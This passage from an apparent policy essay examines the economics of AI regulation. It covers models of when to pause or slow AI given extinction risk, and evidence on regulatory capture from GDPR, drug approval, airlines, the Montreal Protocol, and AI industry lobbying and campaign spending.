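| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist; sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, based on present evidence. The case for delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.

Different dangers call for different kinds of learning. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as pupils and teachers do. His argument against waiting is a good one for the harms he has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It is weak for extinction, because the proof that AI is dangerous might be the catastrophe itself. Smaller failures could still give warning,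 but only if they resemble the larger danger.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that testing a finished model with a limited group of users before full release can produce the best outcome for society. Their policy is a form of pre-release approval. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a model at once or must test it in such a sandbox, and after a test decides whether to allow release or withdraw the model. A tax on harm does worse because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes.

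### Growth against extinction

If the possible harm is extinction, when to act depends heavily on how much people would value becoming very rich. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to notes on a lecture, published by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), a planner in his simple model chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the value of survivors' consumption.

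Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compounded continuously, but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and that each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before (logarithmic utility). The best length of time to use the AI is then 1/0.01 − 6/0.10, or 40 years. Over that time there is a one-in-three chance of extinction, and people who survive end up about 55 times as rich.

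That conclusion does not hold if the value of consumption has a ceiling. With another standard formula, in which even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth more valuable than it is today, the planner stops after about four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%. The two formulas describe today's choices about small risks and small gains similarly, but they differ greatly on the value of a 55-fold gain, which nobody has experienced. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same dependence in a wider set of scenarios. With a realistic aversion to risk, their planner pays a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and may forgo transformative AI if the risk cannot reach zero. The potential wealth can outweigh the danger only if value has no ceiling, and even then the planner pays heavily for safety.

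*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much safety spending is worthwhile from the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of output a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

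At $10 million, a life is worth more than 100 years of output per person. If the disaster in the break-even example killed everyone, the risk needed to justify the 0.2% precaution would therefore fall from 0.1% to below 0.02%. But Jones is estimating the value of spending on safety, and an opponent of licensing could accept every number and ask the government to fund research instead, which need not delay any products.

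The case for caution is more complicated if AI lets people live much longer, because that benefit is measured in years of life, as the risk is, and a ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't reduce it. In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this benefit when analyzing when superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, should arrive for the sake of people now alive. Roughly 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of everyone living. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, which is a very large assumption, a year's delay would help people now alive only if it cut the chance of a fatal catastrophe by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

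A regulator who also counted future generations would accept a longer delay, because those generations would lose everything to extinction and little to a year's wait. The timing of a pause matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a multi-phase model of Bostrom's in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. That would be an argument against the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but not against pauses altogether.

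### Setting a speed limit

Most of these models assume a benevolent planner who controls the technology, but real regulators face firms that know more than they do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, where a firm learns by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass. Scaling is irreversible. The firm gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, so it tends to scale too fast. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or how it learns.

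Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is to cap how far the firm may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given only what it knows, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may choose any pace below it. This gives society the best worst-case result, because the cap stops the firm from going too fast and still lets it go slower. When the firm does go slower, it usually has a reason, such as private evidence of danger, and society gains at least as much from its restraint as it loses.

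They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace as events unfold. This is an advantage over a tax schedule that seems sensible today but no longer makes sense in three years. But the proof assumes that the regulator serves the public and can measure how far the technology has scaled. A captured agency could set the same kind of limit wherever the industry wanted it.

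Extra time is also worth more if researchers use it to make AI safer, but nobody has measured how productive that research is. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both that risk stays below about 1% a month and that no milestone is delayed by more than a year. His inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. These estimates are far more pessimistic than the tournament's medians.

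In that scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Under Gan's central assumption, each halving takes 2.9 months even if safety research gets all of the developer's computing power, for a total of about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the one-year grace period. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

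If safety research is productive enough, the developer can do it first and build the stronger models afterwards. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed research schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half. One version of this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under that version, customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years. Under another version, with seven and a half months of safety research, they lose 4.1% over five years at the central assumption.

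Going slowly doesn't reduce every kind of danger. In Gan's model, part of the risk comes from building a stronger AI system and part from having a dangerous one in use, and a slower pace keeps the dangerous one in use for more months. If safety research achieved nothing and all the danger came from systems already in use, going slowly would make a catastrophe more likely.

His companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), explains why developers might go too fast even if they fear the result. A developer that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market, while its rivals share the extra danger. With the same pessimistic inputs, three rivals finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. If only one developer holds back, it achieves much less, because its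 rivals slow only partly. Gan also finds that the White House accord signed by six AI and chip companies in September 2026 does not slow the race in his model, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

This complicates the entrenchment objection. In Gan's model, each additional rival adds to the total risk, so a rule that reduced the number of rivals would have a safety benefit to weigh against higher prices. But his common limit maximises the developers' joint payoff and ignores their customers, much as a cartel would, and Gan acknowledges that it differs from the best outcome for society. The race is also partly an assumption, because he sets the strength of competition so that the model matches the amount of research he expects. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition achieves this.

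### Rules in the wrong place

A safety rule can make products less safe even if everyone obeys it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyze a case in which one company creates a general-purpose AI model and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as in a hospital. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. Safety can fall when the government sets a low standard for the specialist alone.

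A small version of their model shows how. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each company 1, and a company that contributes *x* units pays *x*²/2. Without regulation, each company contributes 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company makes 1.5. If the government requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.8 units, the creator can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 anyway. The specialist pays 1.62 to do so and makes only 0.18, which is still better than quitting. The creator's profit rises to 1.8, and the safety of the product falls from 2 to 1.8.

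If the government also required the creator to supply 1 unit, the product would return to 2. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. This matters for the common proposal to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models. A leading developer might support that proposal because it could drop safety work and leave its smaller customers to pay for it. But regulating only the uses lowers safety only if the standard is weak and the creator would otherwise have invested in safety.

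### When the rule is hard to undo

These models examine whether society can withdraw a harmful technology in much more detail than whether it can withdraw a harmful rule. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, restrictions end on the planned date, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's, the regulator moves the limit whenever the evidence changes. Yandle's account of coalitions between believers and profiteers is a reason to doubt that legislatures lift or adjust rules this reliably.

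A comparison, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on whether a rule can be repealed. There is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and regulators will know for certain in a year. A rule that costs 1 a year would prevent the harm in the meantime. If regulators can repeal the rule when the danger proves imaginary, acting now beats waiting as long as the harm would be more than 10. If the rule is certain to last another 20 years, there is a 90% chance that its cost over those years will be wasted. The expected cost of acting now then rises from 1 to 19, and the harm has to exceed 190. If there is only a 10% chance that the rule can't be repealed, the harm has to exceed 28.

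Waiting also looks better when the harm is reversible. If regulators could repair nine-tenths of the damage afterwards, each of those figures would be ten times as large, and waiting would usually be the better choice. Sunstein's advice to buy an option applies to laws as well as to technologies, since a legislature that passes a permanent rule gives up the option of learning more first. A sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it, would bring the 190 back towards 10, provided they let the rule expire when the danger turns out not to be real.

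## Evidence from other regulated industries

Frontier AI laws are too recent for anyone to know whether they drive firms out of the market, so critics of early rules cite studies of other regulation, mainly European privacy law and American drug approval. A good before-and-after study needs a comparison group that the rule didn't affect, because otherwise researchers may blame the rule for changes that would have happened anyway.

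### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. A firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU needs a legal basis, such as their consent, and must let them see, correct and delete the data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The law applies to one-person app developers as well as Google, so if compliance costs drive out small firms, the effect should be visible in the markets it covers.

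*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effects. The study followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. By the end of 2018 the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%.

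Users lost little from the departures, because the apps that left had only about 3% of the market. The new apps that never appeared were probably a bigger loss. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers can hardly tell in advance which apps will succeed. If so, a cost that discourages half of all launches also prevents nearly half of the successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that once all the apps from before the law have gone, users lose 32% of the value they got from apps. If developers can predict success even slightly, the estimate drops to 17.5%.

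Janßen and colleagues had no proper comparison group. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. They conclude that the law affected developers worldwide, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would look much the same. In *Response*, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that this is what happened. They point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and that Apple's store had no similar collapse. It is also hard to imagine developers' own decisions explaining the loss of 116,654 apps from Google's store on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before enforcement.

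Janßen and colleagues support their explanation by noting that apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps. But Google was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules, which could also explain the difference. Their survey of 650 German developers is more helpful. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

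The decline in new apps is also harder to blame on Google, because Apple's store had a similar decline. The decline began on both stores before enforcement, which could mean that developers were planning ahead or that the app boom was ending. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

Whether that loss was worth it depends on how much people value privacy. Janßen and colleagues put the long-run loss at $28.74 per user each year, though they have little confidence in the dollar figure, and the gain from less intrusive apps at between $1.13 and $11.25. But in a survey described by Johnson (2023) in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Polish students were willing to pay €6.50 a month, or €78 a year, for the rights that the law gave them, which is more than the estimated loss. The students didn't actually have to pay, and the rights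 cover far more than apps. Still, economists have studied the law's costs to firms much more thoroughly than its benefits to users, and citing only the costs doesn't show that the law was a mistake.

### Websites and their suppliers

A rule can also help incumbents by making their customers cautious. Websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video, and under the GDPR a site takes a legal risk when it shares visitors' data with them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites just before enforcement began and 13 times afterwards. Within a week of enforcement, the average number of suppliers per site fell about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

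The sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. The total rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Google and Facebook account for all the increase, since concentration among the other suppliers fell.

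A score of 171 is still very low. At the time, American competition authorities considered a market highly concentrated if its score was above 2,500. But the overall score combines very different services, and some of the narrower markets were already above that threshold. In visitor statistics, which Google dominated, the score rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

By the end of 2018 the overall rise in concentration had disappeared. Much of it lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where concentration was still 6.3% above its starting level. This counts against the entrenchment objection, which requires a lasting gain, but doesn't refute it. European regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they realised that. If so, a strictly enforced law might have had a lasting effect. Alternatively,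 the industry may have been growing anyway, which Johnson and colleagues couldn't check because they had no unaffected group of websites for comparison.

Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. They found that even sites with audiences outside the EU reduced their use of suppliers, which shows how hard it is to find websites that the law did not affect.

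### Money for new companies

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU from 2014 to 2019 with those in the United States, a plausible comparison group. After enforcement of the GDPR began, the monthly number of deals for European technology companies fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. First rounds of funding, which get new companies started, fell by 17.8%. In a companion analysis, deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2%, and deals with investors from the company's own country fell by 12.1%. The difference may be because foreign investors found it harder to judge what the law would cost.

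Deals fell more than average for the youngest companies. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the publisher of the original study, the drop was 30.3% for companies up to three years old.

The American comparison has two weaknesses. If investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, each diverted deal counted twice in the gap, as a European loss and an American gain. Anything else that hurt European technology companies in 2018 would also look like an effect of the law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%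 in relative terms. That makes it more likely that the law drove some American investors away, but the figure covers only one kind of deal.

Johnson cites similar evidence from within Britain, where industries that the data regulator scrutinised more closely had 12% less entry and 13% more exit than others. The GDPR studies are fairly good evidence that a broad law with large fines and unclear requirements discourages new firms. They are much less reliable on how large the effect is and how long it lasts.

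### New drugs and medical devices

Since 1938, American companies have had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug is safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that a drug works. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost of the second requirement.

Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the change. According to Mulligan (2022), Peltzman found that they introduced only 16, and that the number of new drugs fell by 54% relative to Britain. The comparison with Britain helps rule out influences common to both countries, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from effective drugs that never arrived than they saved by not buying useless ones. The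 net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

One reply is that Congress wanted fewer new drugs, because it wanted to get rid of the ineffective ones. Peltzman accepted this and used expert evaluations of drugs to estimate how much waste the law prevented, so his conclusion depends on those evaluations as well as on the count of new drugs. A count also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a slight variation on an existing pill. In 1977 the political scientist David Seidman described the "exceedingly chilly reception" that the policy community gave to attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug regulation.

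For AI, the more important limitation is that Peltzman studied a requirement to prove that drugs work, while proposals for approving frontier models are about safety, not usefulness. In the late 1950s, when companies already needed safety clearance for every new drug, reviews took about seven months on average and a record number of new drugs reached the market, more than 50 a year by one count.

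Yet the period after 1962 shows how expensive an approval system can become. By 1976 the estimated cost of developing a drug had reached $24 million, at least ten times the figure in the early 1960s, and smaller American firms had dropped out of drug discovery. Science was also changing, so regulation may not be the only cause.

In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan examines the effects of lowering a barrier to entry. Reforms in 2017 made it easier to get approval for generic drugs, the cheap copies that companies may sell once a patent runs out. Many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. He estimates that easier entry discourages some invention, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose. The earlier approval rules had therefore been protecting existing manufacturers, whether or not anyone intended that.

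Approval can also penalise the first firm to develop a new kind of product. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied FDA approvals of high-risk medical devices. The first device of its kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. Technical novelty explained little of the gap, and reviews went faster after the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, so much of the delay seems to have come from regulators working out what to ask for. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which would fit with their being less able to afford the wait.

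In frontier AI the pioneers are usually the incumbents, so a similar delay would give followers time to catch up, the reverse of what the entrenchment objection predicts. A small company with an unfamiliar kind of system would fare much worse, because it would have to pay its staff while officials decided how to test the system.

### Airlines, and a regulator that kept competitors out

Airline regulation is the standard example of what Stigler feared. Between 1938 and 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In those four decades it admitted no new trunk carriers, the airlines that flew the main long-distance routes. A Senate subcommittee counted 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline industry between 1950 and 1974, and the board granted none.

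Airline regulation has an unusually good comparison group because the Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority over flights within a single state. Airlines flying within California and Texas often charged about half as much as regulated carriers did for trips of similar length. The regulated airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, many of them half empty. Much of what passengers overpaid therefore went to flying empty seats rather than to profit.

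Congress passed a law in 1978 that ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's (CAB) control over airline entry and fares but left the safety rules alone. The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, continued to certify aircraft, pilots and airlines. New carriers entered the market, and the rate of fatal accidents continued its long decline. Probably the most useful lesson of the case is that the rules limiting competition could be removed without removing the ones that protected passengers. A law that let an AI agency decide how many developers the market needs, or what they may charge, would deserve the suspicion that the CAB earned, but a law requiring every developer above a certain size to pass the same safety test would not, or at least not for that reason.

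But airlines are an imperfect match for AI developers, because they buy aircraft that the manufacturer has already had certified. A developer of frontier models is more like the manufacturer, and only two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all of the world's large airliners. The enormous cost of designing an airliner would keep the number small under any rules, so certification can't be the only cause. Still, the success of new airlines after 1978 doesn't show that strict safety approval is harmless to competition among the firms that need it.

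### Ozone, and a rule that paid both sides

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed controls for most of the following decade, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. The next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it. Later amendments required them to phase the chemicals out.

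DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides, which made it the bootlegger in Yandle's terms, with environmentalists as the Baptists. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, while substitutes would sell for more and required research that only a few large chemical firms could afford. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes and keep foreign producers from undercutting American ones with the old chemicals.

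The public gained as well. Governments have almost eliminated CFCs, and according to a 2022 international scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The agreement was also a precaution. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers did not firmly establish that CFCs were the cause until some months after governments signed the protocol in September 1987.

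Advocates of early AI rules can fairly cite the Montreal Protocol against the claim that corporate support discredits a law. It is a weaker precedent for acting on the risk of extinction from AI. In 1987, governments had a testable chemical theory and an ozone hole they could measure from the ground, and they could expect industry to find other ways to cool refrigerators. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a capable model they are barred from releasing.

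The substitutes also caused harm. Some early ones still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did, and others were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to cut back. So a remedy that suits the industry can need correcting later, even when it is far better than doing nothing.

### What carries over to AI

These rules differ from one another, and from proposals for AI, in who has to comply and whether anyone needs permission first.

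| Rule | What a firm needs permission to do | Are small firms covered? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Nothing, as far as the regulator is concerned | Yes, nearly all |
| Drug approval since 1962 | Sell each new drug | Yes |
| Airline regulation, 1938–1978 | Enter the market, open a route, change a fare | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Make or import CFCs beyond a shrinking national limit | Yes, but there were few producers |
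| Transparency rule for frontier models | Nothing | Mostly exempt |
| Pre-release approval for frontier models | Release each covered model | Depends on the threshold |

Most frontier AI rules exempt small developers, but the people who gave up on apps had to meet the law's requirements themselves. The sharp fall in new apps is therefore a poor guide to what those rules would do. It would be a better guide to the effects of a law that covered every company using AI.

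The results on website suppliers apply to AI more easily, because they don't depend on whether the small supplier has to comply. Websites dropped lesser-known suppliers partly to protect themselves. Suppose a law makes hospitals and banks liable for harm caused by the AI systems they use, and exempts small developers from testing. A hospital's lawyers may then insist on a well-known developer that has passed the tests, and the small developer would lose a customer because of its exemption. Investors might similarly avoid a company below the compute threshold if they expected it to grow past the threshold, or expected legislators to lower it. These risks are a reason to make the requirements clear and let small developers take the tests voluntarily, though nobody has yet measured either effect in AI.

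Investors can also move their money abroad, so Jia and colleagues think each country may attract more investment by keeping its own rules lax, even if all countries would be better off with strict ones. The same could happen with AI, but it is less likely if the rules depend on where the customer is, as the GDPR's do, because a developer that wants to sell in a large market has to comply wherever it is based.

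Drug approval is a much better analogy for pre-release approval of AI models than for a transparency rule, which delays no product. A drug agency holds up many separate medicines, each for a limited group of patients. An AI agency might hold up only a few models a year, but thousands of companies could be waiting to build on each one, so a seven-month review would affect far more people than the number of models suggests. If Stern's results for medical devices apply to AI, officials could shorten the wait by publishing the tests before the first developer has to take them.

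## Interviews and records of industry influence

The airline and drug industries can show how a protective rule affects a market, but not what AI companies want from governments today. To learn this, researchers have interviewed people who work on AI policy, coded news reports and analysed what companies write to regulators. Lobbying and election filings also show where the industry's money went. Most of this evidence is about whether companies push for stricter rules that would keep rivals out or for weaker ones, and much less of it shows whether they succeeded.

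### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Kevin Wei, a technology policy fellow at RAND, and three co-authors conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. They looked for experts at government and civil society institutions, on published lists of AI policy specialists, through Google and through personal referrals. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working at a developer of general-purpose AI models. This meant companies could not play down their influence in the interviews, but it also excluded the people who knew most about what the companies were asking for.

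Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering what officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China, and pressed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the underlying models. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

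Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce rules that were too weak, or none. One European researcher described attempts to soften the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

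Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, the central concern of the entrenchment objection. In one, a think-tank executive said that developers were not yet trying to create regulatory barriers because they had not built a successful business from their products. That reason is now outdated. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, from March 2026, counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the most highly valued startups in history, and companies worth that much have markets to defend.

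An economist gave a more durable reason, saying that worrying about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Compliance costs of $10 million would add only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. This is a good answer for new companies training frontier models, but not for small developers training cheaper models, if the rules cover them.

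A former congressional staffer gave the account closest to Stigler's theory, saying that a large company may want the law to require whatever it already does, so that it spends nothing extra and its competitors have to catch up.

Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy, but they disagreed about its goals. Preventing harm came up as a goal of regulation in 15 interviews, but interviewees named 14 goals in all, including innovation, fairness, privacy and legal certainty. Without a shared view of the public interest, they had no common test for capture. At the time of the interviews, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

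### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), searched news coverage for evidence of industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025.

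Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that Birhane and colleagues regard as a justification for capture. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 articles and appeals to competitiveness in 12. None of the 11 recurring arguments was for stricter rules.

That agrees with what the interviewees said, but the method made the result likely. The list of mechanisms has no entry for a company that asks for strict rules to burden its rivals, so a coder could record such a case only under a general entry, such as lobbying. An argument can also be true even if it serves a company's interests. For instance, Europe's privacy law probably did discourage new firms, and a business that says so isn't necessarily engaging in regulatory capture.

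The counts are not very reliable. Two people coded each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This corrects plain mistakes, but another team might still have reached different totals.

The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected for their relevance to capture, and in 3% of the Reuters articles. Reuters supplied three-quarters of the sample, so a change in its reporting habits would look like a change in the industry.

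Some of the most common mechanisms involve companies ignoring or stretching existing law on privacy, copyright, competition or labour. Such conduct may be a good reason for tougher enforcement, but it isn't regulatory capture, because it doesn't involve influence over how rules are made.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs and that their results cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their study usefully catalogues methods of capture and the arguments that accompany them, but it gives little support to that conclusion.

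### What companies tell regulators in writing

American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. Some legal scholars fear "information capture", in which companies swamp officials with technical material that nobody else has the staff to check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited.

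Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organisation did, which suggests they were not overwhelming regulators with research. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

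Businesses also did not cite their own work unusually often. Thirty-eight organisations made 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own work, and of these organisations, ten were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

The interviews from 2024 fit this result. Only one interviewee mentioned companies overloading officials with information, while nine mentioned companies managing information, mostly by withholding it. A company that wants few rules has little reason to put its data on the public record. It may also leave the detailed argument to trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

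But counting citations doesn't measure influence. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules, and an official may learn more from one page by a developer than from 40 academic references. The study also didn't record what each commenter wanted, so it cannot show whether businesses asked for stricter or weaker rules. Many of the 40 proposals have not led to any regulation, so for those there is no outcome to compare with the requests.

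### Lobbying in Washington

The public reports that lobbyists in Washington have to file show a sharp rise in lobbying on AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many worked for several clients, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of all lobbyist-client pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce used the most lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

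Bloomberg Government calculated that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The true figure could be lower, because firms don't have to divide their fees by subject, so a contract that covers taxes, trade and AI may count in full. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out companies' own lobbying staff.

Developers that specialise in AI still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, though they are catching up. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that in the third quarter of 2025 Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, on AI and many other subjects. A year later, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported quarterly records of $2.15 million for the chip maker Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic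 and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Those filings add up to $5.79 million, while the $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's total. The companies use different accounting methods, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.

A head count can't establish Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Congress fails to pass many laws for many reasons, and the filings list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. Corporate clients also don't all want the same thing. The trade association for American record companies paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely to protect copyright against AI developers. Health care, finance and manufacturing companies lobby on AI too, and many of them, as customers, have reason to resist rules that would keep new suppliers out.

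Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that AI companies were lobbying as much to win government support for the industry as to deter regulation. If so, growth in the lobbying totals is a poor measure of how hard companies are fighting any particular law.

### The 2026 midterm elections

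Campaign money is easier to interpret, because the groups that spend it say what they want. Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of the industry-backed group's races were undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
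|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

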